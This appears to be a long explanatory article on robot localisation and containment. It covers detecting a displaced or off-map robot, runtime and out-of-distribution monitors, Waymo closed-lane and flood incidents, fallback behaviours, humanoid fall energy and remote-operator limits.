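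Random particles become less effective as the building gets larger. On a hospital floor of 3,000 m², a random particle has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of landing within 25 cm of the robot. If the particle's heading must also be within 15° of the robot's, the chance is about 1 in 180,000. Even with 1,000 random particles per update, it would take about 180 updates on average for one to land close enough.

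Bilevich and colleagues replaced this random search with a systematic one in their July 2026 study. Their program starts with a box that contains every possible position and heading. It splits the box into eight, throws out those in which too few of the sixteen measured distances could match the map, and repeats this until the remaining boxes are tiny. Only about 70% to 80% of the distances have to match, to allow for people and moved chairs. The program then uses the robot's movements to choose among the remaining positions.

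They compared it with the Nav2 version of AMCL on a real robot. At each of three sites, they picked the robot up and put it down in ten places, with people nearby and some of the furniture moved. The robot then drove slowly forwards until the program settled on a single position.

| Site | Area | AMCL settled | Average time | New method settled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20 m² | 7 of 10 | 59 s | 10 of 10 | under 1 s |
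| Flat | 70 m² | 2 of 10 | 57 s | 10 of 10 | 12 s |
| Whole floor | 600 m² | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 16 s |

The gap is too large to be chance, though 30 successes out of 30 is still consistent with a true success rate of about 90%. The comparison also doesn't measure how well AMCL detects a displacement, because the researchers triggered its search of the whole map as soon as they put the robot down. The new method doesn't need this trigger. It searches the whole map every time, so a displaced robot's new position is among the candidates from the first scan.

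A robot that has to drive to find its position may hit something or roll down a staircase. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a robot that stands still and takes a single laser scan. The program spreads candidate positions about 1 m apart over the floor that the robot can reach. It calculates what the laser would measure at each one, ranks the candidates by how closely this matches the real scan, and tests the most promising ones in 32 directions.

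They tested it in two buildings, at eight marked places in each, with 20 runs per place. A run succeeded if the program found the robot's position to within 50 cm and its heading to within 30° in 30 seconds or less. The average success rate was about 85%, compared with 58% for the best of three existing methods. It usually took between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds, while that method took 10 to 29.

The program succeeded in at least 80% of runs at 14 of the 16 places, but in only 10% and 5% of runs at the other two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to places that are hard to distinguish in one scan. A robot at such a place gains little from scanning again, so it has to move or use another sensor.

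*Guide-LLM* (2024) also tested detection, using a robot that guides people with visual impairments. The robot uses a language model to compare what it sees with what it should see. The researchers teleported it to another place 50 times during trips through an office. Most failures occurred in corridors with few features or in places that looked alike. In some cases the model detected that the robot was in the wrong place but continued along the old route. A detector therefore has to stop the robot directly, rather than through the software that plans its route.

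### Six identical corridors

In *Motion Planning in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces (M3P)*, Agarwal, Tamjidi and Chakravorty (2015) simulated a warehouse with six identical corridors that lead into two passages, which also look alike. They moved the robot into the second corridor while it was on its way to a goal. The software detected the change and listed one possible position in each corridor.

It then narrowed down the list by driving:

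- The robot left its corridor. If it had started in the third or fourth, there would now have been a corner on its left. It detected none, so the software deleted both positions.
- The robot drove on. From the first or sixth corridor it would have come to a corner, and again there was none.
- The second and fifth corridors remained. The robot carried on until it reached a landmark that exists only once in the warehouse, which settled the question.

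The software has to choose these movements carefully, because a route that is clear from one corridor may lead into a wall from another. It plans a route for each possible position and simulates that route from all the others. It then picks the route that should eliminate the most positions, with a heavy penalty for collisions. On a laptop of the time, the software needed 51 seconds to draw up the list and 59 seconds to plan the first movement, but less than 4 seconds to plan a movement once only two positions were left.

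The robot's own path can rule out positions too. *Map as The Hidden Sensor* (2019) describes a method for a robot that has no camera or laser, only its wheel movements and a map. If the robot has just driven 10 m straight ahead, it cannot have started 5 m from a wall in that direction. The method keeps several possible positions until the path has ruled out the wrong ones.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their method always ends with a single position if the map does not change and each possible position has a route that would confirm it. But they assume that one of the listed positions is correct. Their software deletes a position when its weight falls below 1% of the total. Because the weights always add up to 100%, one position remains even if the robot is at none of the listed positions.

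### When the robot is no longer on its map

A robot can be carried off its map, for example when a technician unloads it on the wrong floor or a thief takes it home. This is the most serious kind of displacement for containment, because the robot is then certainly outside its permitted area. It is also the kind that researchers have studied least. *Robot localization in a mapped environment using Adaptive Monte Carlo algorithm* defines the kidnapped robot problem as a move to a new location on the map, which excludes moves off the map.

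Most methods search only the map, so they may give a position on it even when the robot is somewhere else. An augmented particle filter scatters random particles over the map and keeps those that fit best. Zhang and colleagues' program scores candidate positions from 0 to 1 and stops early if one exceeds 0.95. If none does, it returns the best candidate, even if the match is poor. The program also considers only places the robot could have driven to from the map's starting point, although a person can carry it into a room it cannot enter by itself.

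The remedy is to add "not on this map" to the list of possible answers. Suppose that one in five moves takes the robot off the map, and that a scan fits the map well 95% of the time when the robot is on the map and 10% of the time when it is off. After a poor fit, the probability that the robot is off the map rises from 20% to 82%. After a good fit, it falls to less than 3%.

These figures depend on how much the new place resembles the old one. Hospital floors often have the same layout, so a scan taken on the floor below might fit the map 90% of the time. A good fit would then leave the probability at 19%, so the scan would provide almost no information.

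To set a minimum fit, engineers need to know how well a scan fits the map when the robot is where it should be. Bilevich and colleagues measured this by leaving five laser scanners in their laboratory for a month and in a kitchenette for a week. On average, between 75% and 83% of the measured distances agreed with the map, depending on the room and how close the robot would have been to a wall. The rest disagreed because the lasers hit people or furniture that had been moved.

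Their method could in principle recognise a robot that is off its map. They prove that the method always finds a position close to the true one if enough of the distances match. An empty list of positions therefore means either that the robot is not on the map or more distances than usual are blocked. A crowd around the robot would empty the list only until the crowd moved on. If the list stays empty for several minutes after the robot has stopped, the map is probably the wrong one.

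A list that is not empty proves less, particularly on a large map. Suppose a wrong position agrees with each measured distance one time in five by chance, and the rule requires 12 out of 16 to agree. If the distances are independent, about one wrong position in 300,000 passes. But a floor of 600 m² has 4.3 million combinations of position and heading, counted in steps of 10 cm and 5°, so about 14 would pass and a robot that was off the map would appear to be on it. A stricter tolerance that halved the chance of agreement to one in ten would reduce the expected number to 0.005, but it would also reject more correct positions when the map is slightly inaccurate. Measuring more distances also helps, but less than this calculation implies, because neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same wall.

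Satellite and radio signals do not have this weakness because they do not depend on the shape of the room. A satellite geofence still works if the robot is in another town. An indoor robot can use satellites as a simple alarm, because if it suddenly receives many strong signals, it is probably outside. A lack of signals does not show that the robot is in the right building, since it would also receive nothing in the hospital next door.

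A robot that works indoors can check whether it still receives signals from the building's transmitters. If a hospital robot receives none of the hospital's Wi-Fi signals, it has probably left the hospital, or its receiver has failed. This check can detect that a robot has been driven some streets away, but it can miss a robot in the car park because the Wi-Fi may reach that far. To tell which floor it is on, the robot would have to compare signal strengths with measurements taken on each floor beforehand.

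In *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data*, Ballesteros-Jerez, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to locate a robot from radio readings, using data from 252,004 points spaced 5 mm apart. They also simulated someone suddenly moving a small robot. With 64 antennas and no added noise, the average error along the route was 3.6 cm. It rose to 4.9 cm when they smoothed the positions with a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from the robot's previous motion. The filter took a long time to catch up after the jump, so a displacement detector should use the unsmoothed positions. The network gives coordinates for any input, even signals from a building it was not trained on, so it would need a separate check on whether the signals resemble its training data.

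Place recognition is the method that comes closest to detecting that a robot is somewhere not on its map. A robot that builds its own map must determine whether each new camera image shows a place it has already visited. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Tsintotas, Bampis and Gasteratos, 2022) explains that the software scores each stored image for similarity to the new one and rejects matches that score below a threshold. If nothing matches, it adds the new image to the map as a new place. A false match can ruin the whole map, so designers set the threshold to avoid nearly all false matches, while trying to miss few true ones.

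A strict threshold for matching places suits containment, since wrongly accepting a match is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. But a robot with a strict threshold will sometimes fail to recognise its own corridor. Tsintotas and colleagues describe changes of lighting and season as an unsolved problem, so a robot might report that it has left its map when somebody has only switched off the lights. A mapping robot keeps exploring when it finds a new place, but a robot with a fixed permitted area should treat any new place as forbidden.

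There is little evidence on how well these methods work for a robot that is off its map. Bilevich et al., Zhang et al., Agha-mohammadi et al., Agarwal et al., and Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar all moved their robots from one place on the map to another, so their results do not show how often a program would report a position on the map for a robot that is outside it.

Researchers could easily run such a test by carrying a robot to places outside its map, having the program search the whole map each time, and counting how often it reports a position. The result would largely depend on the places chosen. A car park looks nothing like a ward, so almost any minimum fit would rule it out. The floor below would be much harder to rule out, and a numbered tag beside each lift would probably help more than a better laser. An air pressure sensor could also help, since pressure changes by about 50 pascals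 over a storey of 4 m. The weather can change it by more than that in a few hours, so the sensor would have to stay on during the move.

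## How can a robot tell that its surroundings no longer suit it?

In June 2026 a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot approached a house in Chandler, Arizona, where a police SWAT team was using flash-bang explosives on a window. According to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), officers ordered the robot to turn around, and a DoorDash technician eventually collected it. Dot was in the neighbourhood to deliver food, and nothing in the report suggests that it was lost. A geofence would not have stopped it unless somebody had closed the street on its map. Methods for detecting displacement would not have helped either, because the houses and kerbs still matched the map.

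### Driverless cars in closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis have had a similar problem on American freeways, entering closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The first 13 entries led Waymo to recall 3,871 cars in June. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the American road safety authority, that six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said his car accelerated to 70 mph (113 km/h) in the closed lane and nobody answered his calls for help.

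Waymo attributes the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better recognition alone would therefore not have been enough. The June update also changed the priorities and made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo changed its operations as well, to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more.

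The problem recurred in the autumn, with eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, but it was still working on a permanent remedy.

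Each car very rarely makes this mistake, which helps explain why tests can miss it. Eleven entries in 40 days across 4,488 cars amount to about one per car every 45 years. But the entries came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 on three days. All the cars run similar software, so if one misreads a closure, others may well misread it too. A fleet operator can limit the damage by closing the road to every car as soon as one has entered by mistake.

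Waymo filed another recall on the same day because its cars did not always obey police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If a robot loses sight of whoever imposed a restriction, its software should keep the restriction in force until it has positive evidence that the restriction is over, such as a signal to proceed.

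According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This claim is compatible with the recalls, because a car that avoids crashes on ordinary roads can still fail to recognise a closed road.

### Checking measurable conditions

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the conditions assumed in the design still hold. The simplest kind compares sensor readings with the limits in the robot's operational design domain (ODD). A pavement delivery robot might use rules like these:

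| Condition | Example of a limit | How the robot checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | light rain only | rain sensor | a deep puddle after the rain has stopped |
| Light | at least 10 lux | light sensor | glare from low sun |
| Slope | at most 1 in 12 | inertial unit | ice on a gentle slope |
| Road type | pavements only | position on the map | a pavement that police have just closed |

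The limits need a margin for measurement errors. If the limit is a slope of 1 in 12, or 4.8°, and the sensor can be off by 1°, the robot should stop at a reading of 3.8°, or about 1 in 15. Such rules have the advantage that people can read and test them. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify monitors of this kind and have them certified.

A monitor can check only the conditions it has data for. Dario and colleagues built one for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The ODD required clear daylight, no fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a cone-shaped approach area. The monitor checked only the six numbers that describe the approach: the distance to the runway, the vertical and sideways angles of the path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Because the image collection had no weather data,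 the monitor would have accepted an image taken in fog if those six numbers were within limits.

Sensors cannot directly measure conditions that are not physical quantities, such as whether the police have closed a street. A robot can download a list of planned roadworks, but the list will not include unplanned closures such as those for a police raid. To detect those, the robot has to recognise cones, tape or uniforms in its camera images, usually with a neural network trained on examples. It can therefore follow the rule "do not enter closed streets" only as reliably as the network recognises closures.

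### Checking whether an image resembles the training data

Neural networks tend to work well on data similar to their training data and less well on anything else. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs that differ from the training data, even if nobody anticipated the particular difference. Dario and colleagues used a simple method for their runway images:

1. For every training image, the software calculates four properties: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
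2. It fits a curve to the distribution of each property. Dario and colleagues used beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 that can lean to either side.
3. The engineers decide how much of each curve to cut off as too extreme, for example 1%. The rest is the permitted range.
4. During operation, the software calculates the same four properties for each new image and rejects the image if any of them is outside its range.

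Suppose the permitted range for brightness is 0.25 to 0.70. An image taken facing a low sun might have a brightness of 0.82, so the monitor would reject it before the network processed it.

The cut-off also determines how many ordinary images the monitor rejects. If it cuts 1% from each of the four properties and they are independent, it rejects 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of images like those in the training set. To get this down to 0.1%, the engineers would have to cut only 0.025% from each property, which is one or two of Dario and colleagues' 6,410 training images. The limit would then depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve at its ends, where there is hardly any data to check it.

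The rejection rate rises further in new places. The training images showed 22 runways. The monitor rejected 19% of the test images, which showed 79 other runways. Engineers should therefore set the cut-off using images from places outside the training set, or the robot will keep stopping when it moves to a new site.

This method detects changes in how an image looks, but not in what it shows. Hodge and colleagues call a change in appearance a covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a network trained on daytime images may be used at night. They list weather as a cause, along with faults such as a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, or a program that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. Biased data can also be a cause, since some situations may be too dangerous or expensive to record.

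Unfamiliar content, such as a new type of object, is called a semantic shift. A police cordon at noon might have ordinary brightness, colours and edges, and so pass all four checks. Detecting it requires a more complex method that interprets what the image shows.

### Why the ODD and the training data do not match

Ideally, the training data would cover the whole ODD and nothing else. When Dario and colleagues checked an existing collection of 12,212 runway images against their ODD, only 7,868 (64%) were inside it. They removed the rest before training the network.

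The ODD can also include things the network has not learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that recognises traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A rare European sign is inside its ODD, unlike a Chinese one, but the network may not recognise the rare sign if it appears in only a few training images. The network can even fail to recognise a sign that appears in many training images, because the training settings that give the best overall score may not work for that particular sign.

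A monitor that checks whether the car is in Europe would miss both failures with European signs. An out-of-distribution monitor might flag the rare sign, but not the well-represented one, because that image looks like the training data. Dario and colleagues therefore also monitored the network itself. They recorded its internal values each time it correctly detected a runway in the training images, and drew boxes around clusters of these values. During operation, the monitor rejects a detection if the internal values fall outside the boxes.

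### How well the monitors worked

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, for example by missing the runway or marking its position too inaccurately. The table gives the results as percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
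| ODD limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Similarity to training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of images, compared with the monitors' 9.7%. The error rate was 17.7% among the images they accepted, only slightly lower than the 20.2% for all images. The monitor of the network's internal values was the most selective, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to reject images from outside the ODD, not to predict errors.

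The similarity monitor was more useful when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. When the images were badly out of focus, very noisy or far too bright, the monitor rejected them all and so caught every error. But it did not distinguish well between harmless and harmful changes. In moderate fog, the network's error rate rose only to 26%, yet the monitor rejected 79% of the images. With a moderate blur, like the view through frosted glass, the error rate rose to 39%, but the monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors.

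Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors are still unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Their similarity check was deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones may do better. In a 2025 survey of the field, Hodge and colleagues treat out-of-distribution detection as one part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. They say developers also need to plan how the system will respond to an alarm, how to assess what it means and how to correct its cause.

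### False alarms and delay

A low error rate can still cause many false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so if it wrongly raises the alarm on 0.1% of checks, it stops the robot 3.6 times an hour. In a fleet of 40 robots, that is 144 stops an hour. If each takes a supervisor three minutes to resolve, the fleet needs at least eight supervisors just for false alarms. If a robot meets unsuitable conditions once every 100 hours, only one alarm in about 360 is real, and the supervisors may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

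Averaging over time reduces this problem because random errors partly cancel out. The average of n independent readings has only 1/√n of the scatter of a single one. Suppose a monitor scores how unusual each camera image is. On a dry floor the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and on a wet floor they average 0.40 with the same scatter. If the scores follow a bell curve, the monitor could work in any of these ways:

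| Method | False alarms | Typical time to detect a wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if one reading exceeds 0.51 | 3.6 an hour | 7 s |
| Alarm if one reading exceeds 0.60 | one in 9 hours | 44 s |
| Alarm if the average of nine readings exceeds 0.33 | at most one in 9 hours | 6 s |

Raising the threshold for single readings reduces false alarms but makes the monitor much slower to detect the wet floor. Averaging nine readings cuts the scatter to a third, so the threshold can be lower. The delay is then about six seconds, because most of the nine readings must come from the wet floor before their average passes 0.33.

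A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 9 m in six seconds, but a car at 113 km/h travels almost 190 m, so a fast machine has to average its readings over a shorter time. Averaging is also too slow a response to an obvious danger, so a designer can add a second, much higher threshold at which a single reading stops the robot at once.

Averaging works less well when the errors are not independent. If low sun shines into the camera for ten seconds, all ten readings may be high, and the average of nine will be too. To reduce the effect of the glare, the software would have to average over a much longer time, which would add delay. Taking ten readings a second does not solve this, because consecutive images are almost identical and tend to produce the same error.

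An alarm also has to change what the robot does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, makes this point about out-of-distribution detection. It adds that monitoring gives limited protection if it detects a problem too late, or if the operators lack the time, information or authority to intervene. In another Waymo recall, the car could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, then slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

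### Can AI models recognise physical danger?

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, could in principle recognise a police cordon without special training. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models recognise danger and follow a robot's safety rules. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 319 written scenarios based on reports from American hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, and the best models scored about 74%.

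The models were also worse at recognising danger in videos, which are closer to what a robot's camera records, than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People had marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented each injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of this moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a robot at walking pace to move about 1.1 m. About a third of the 287 videos showed a realistic injury. A working robot would see danger far less often, so false alarms would matter more than they did in the test.

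Jindal and colleagues tested whether the models obeyed safety rules by giving them 164 pictures, each with a rule about the robot, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle without breaking the rule. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. One of the eight types of rule was a workspace limit, a geofence around the robot's movements, but the breakdown of GPT-5's violations gives no separate figure for it. The test gives only indirect evidence on containment, because the models pointed at objects in still pictures rather than keeping a moving robot inside a boundary.

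More time to reason generally reduced the violations, especially for small models. Small models are the most likely to run fast enough on a robot's own computer, but they were usually less accurate. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at recognising the type of injury. Jindal and colleagues also gave a robotics model extra training with 200 examples. It then broke fewer rules than any of the major models they tested and needed half as much reasoning text as before.

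These results are from September 2025, and newer models probably do better. Ordinary software needs only a few lines of geometry to check whether a robot is inside a boundary, so the robot does not need a language model for that. The model is more useful for recognising that a street has become a police scene or a building site. It can then send the ordinary software a request to add a forbidden zone, without permission to remove one.

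## What should a robot do once it is out of place?

When a robot detects that somebody has moved it, or that its surroundings no longer suit it, it needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling an operator. The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If a technician unloads a hospital robot on the wrong floor, for example, it can still brake without a map, but it can't plan a route back to its charger because it has no correct starting point.

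| Fallback | What the robot still needs | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Working brakes | Traffic, a blocked fire exit, a slope too slippery to hold, or a robot that needs power to balance |
| Stop at the next safe place | Steering, obstacle detection and a way to recognise a safe place | Blind sensors, or a lost position if only the map shows the safe places |
| Retrace the route | A record of its recent movements and a clear view backwards | Displacement, slipping wheels, or a kerb it can roll down but not climb |
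| Switch off tools but keep moving | A correct position and obstacle detection | A lost position, faulty brakes, or a tool that is holding something |
| Hand over to an operator | A connection, working cameras and enough time | A dead link, a busy operator, or a danger that develops in seconds |

Stopping at once requires the least equipment, so it suits most wheeled robots indoors, but it can be the worst choice on a road. Suppose a delivery robot detects a fault halfway across a street 7 m wide. At 1 m/s, it could reach the kerb in 3.5 seconds. If it instead stops and waits three minutes for help while a car passes every six seconds, 30 cars have to avoid it.

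A robot that has lost its position on the map can still reach the kerb if its camera shows where the kerb is. Even if its wheel sensors are off by 5%, it ends up only 18 cm from the intended spot after 3.5 m. The designer should also set a time limit, such as ten seconds, after which a robot that has found no safe place stops anyway.

A robot can retrace its route by repeating its latest movements in reverse. This requires no map, and the path was recently passable. The method suits a robot that has just driven through a boundary, but only over short distances, because heading errors take it further off course with every metre. It is useless after a displacement, because the robot would repeat the turns of a corridor it is no longer in.

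Switching off a robot's tool helps if the tool is the main danger, as with a mower's blades, but a robot that switches off its gripper may drop what it is holding. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving a robot with reduced abilities its own explicit limits instead of letting it carry on as normal. For example, dirt might cut the range of a cleaning robot's scanner from 2 m to 0.5 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 2 m/s², the highest speed at which the robot can stop in time falls from 2 m/s to 0.7 m/s, whether or not its brushes are running.

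### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco flood

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 a Waymo taxi stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers. It blocked one of the only passable lanes and made an existing traffic jam worse, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

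Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It suspended service throughout the Bay Area at about 11 a.m., and Barmann reports that the robotaxis stayed off the roads for the rest of the day.

Driving on could have been worse for the passengers. At about 10:35, firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city. An earlier Waymo recall addressed the opposite mistake, in which cars slowed down for a flooded lane but didn't stop. The car on Oak Street was right to stay out of deep water, but it stopped where other drivers needed to pass. To choose a better place, its software would have needed to account for which lanes were still usable as well as the danger to the car.

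Another passenger's trip from North Beach to Mission Bay took an hour and a half. He said that his car pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer reach support, perhaps because too many people were calling. A flood affects many cars at once, so a fallback that relies on staff works worst when many cars need help.

Five days later Waymo chose a fallback that needed no decision by the cars. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms and exceptionally high tides arrived. This works for dangers that people can forecast, but it would not have helped with an unannounced road closure.

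### Robots that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its posture. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall and weighing 60 kg loses power while leaning by 2°, and its joints stay rigid, it topples like a pole and hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 m/s. The fall releases about 500 J, compared with 288 J for the 60 kg robot that seriously injured a child dummy in the Swiss crash tests. It could hit anyone within 1.7 m. A real humanoid's knees would probably fold, so it would land closer to its feet and its head would be moving more slowly.

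IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For a humanoid, category 1 is usually better because the robot can crouch before it loses power. If its centre of mass is only 35 cm above the floor by then, about 200 J of potential energy remains. But crouching takes a second or two and needs working motors, so it does not help if the battery fails. Locking the joints keeps the robot upright only if its centre of mass is over its feet when they lock, which is often not the case in mid-stride.

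Four-legged robots don't have as far to fall, but stairs make a fall more dangerous. Rainbow Robotics' *Mechanical Safety*, from the manual for the four-legged RBQ, tells users not to force the robot to stop on stairs or uneven ground. It advises staying about 2 m away there if necessary, because the robot can hit people when it falls or corrects its posture. But the same page tells users to trigger the emergency stop immediately if something is wrong with a joint or leg. These instructions may conflict on a staircase, where a user has about a second to decide which one applies.

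ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In April 2025 the project was still a proposal, and MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a British trade association, invited comments on it. The German standards institute DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). A draft at this stage normally has to go through a public enquiry, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a robot against it.

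Even when it is finished, the standard will apply only to industrial workplaces where public access is prohibited or restricted. It would not cover a two-legged robot serving customers in a shop, and ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to standards such as ISO 13482. A second part will cover how companies install these machines.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The lower speed limits the energy of a collision while the robot is walking, but not the energy of a fall, because a humanoid falls just as hard from a standstill. For balance, the standards require the robot to update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. Both requirements make falls less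 likely while the robot has power.

### How much can a remote operator do?

People are slow to take control of a moving machine. Suppose the operator's video is 0.2 seconds old, the operator needs one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. In those 1.3 seconds, a robot at 1.5 m/s moves 2 m and a car at 50 km/h moves 18 m. An operator who has been busy with another machine may need ten seconds just to understand the scene, during which the car would travel almost 140 m. The machine therefore has to brake or reach a safe place by itself before the operator takes over.

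*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the robot handle fast reactions and people make the decisions that require judgement, such as how to recover. The robot should tell the operator what it was doing, what danger it has detected, which actions are available and how much time remains. The system should also record whether the operator has accepted control. Otherwise the operator and the software may each wait for the other to act.

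A robot under remote control should brake if new commands stop arriving, unlike the Goodwood drone, which kept its motors at their last setting. If it waits half a second before braking, a robot moving at walking pace can still stop within 1.3 m. A robot that has strayed into a basement or a lift is more likely than usual to have no signal, so its last fallback must work without a connection. A phone number on its side lets a passer-by report it.

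Companies want each operator to supervise as many robots as possible. In Seoul, Woowa Brothers runs more than 20 pavement robots for its delivery service Baemin. The company published its operating figures on 2 December 2026, and Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports these changes since the service began in February 2025:

| | At launch | December 2026 |
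|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | more than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | about 2.5 km |
| Distance driven autonomously per month | 56 km | more than 7,000 km |
| Remote interventions per delivery | – | about one eighth of the initial level |
| Robots per operator | 2 or 3 | more than 20 |

The robots now drive 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. 변 (2026) adds in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* that they have driven over 40,000 km autonomously in total and that an operator was already supervising more than ten of them in April 2026.

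The 99.2% refers to distance, which is a poor measure of the operator's workload because a stuck robot covers no distance. On a 2 km trip at 1.5 m/s, an operator might steer the robot for 16 m after it has waited three minutes for help. The steering covers 0.8% of the distance, but the wait takes up 12% of the trip's time. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) has a headline stating that staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with the company's figure, since 0.8% of a 2.5 km trip is 20 m, roughly the width of one main road.

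Woowa Brothers attributes the improvement to a new monitoring system. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the new system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This saves a lot of staff time if the robots detect their own problems. It works much less well for mistakes the software misses, such as driving into a closed lane, because nobody is watching a robot that raises no alarm. A fall in interventions can mean that the robots make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them, so a count of robots that strayed would also be useful.

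Assigning one operator to 20 robots is risky when a single cause can stop them all. If a cloudburst halts all 20 and the operator takes three minutes to deal with each, the last one waits 57 minutes for help. A robot must therefore be able to wait safely for as long as the longest likely queue lasts, which rules out waiting in a traffic lane.

### Restarting after a stop

A robot that has correctly stopped can become unsafe again if it restarts automatically. Suppose a porter lifts a robot on the fourth floor, its wheel-drop switch cuts the motors, and the porter puts it down on the second. The switch can detect that the wheels are back on a floor, but not which floor. If the software then clears the alarm, the robot will start navigating from its old position on the fourth floor and may mistake a staircase for a corridor.

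Restarting automatically is reasonable when the sensor measures the danger itself. If a scanner stops the robot because a person is in the way, the danger ends when the person leaves. A lift sensor detects only the lifting, and the robot is still in the wrong place after it is put down. The software should therefore keep the alarm until somebody has confirmed where the robot is, even if the robot is switched off and on, which is the first thing many people try.

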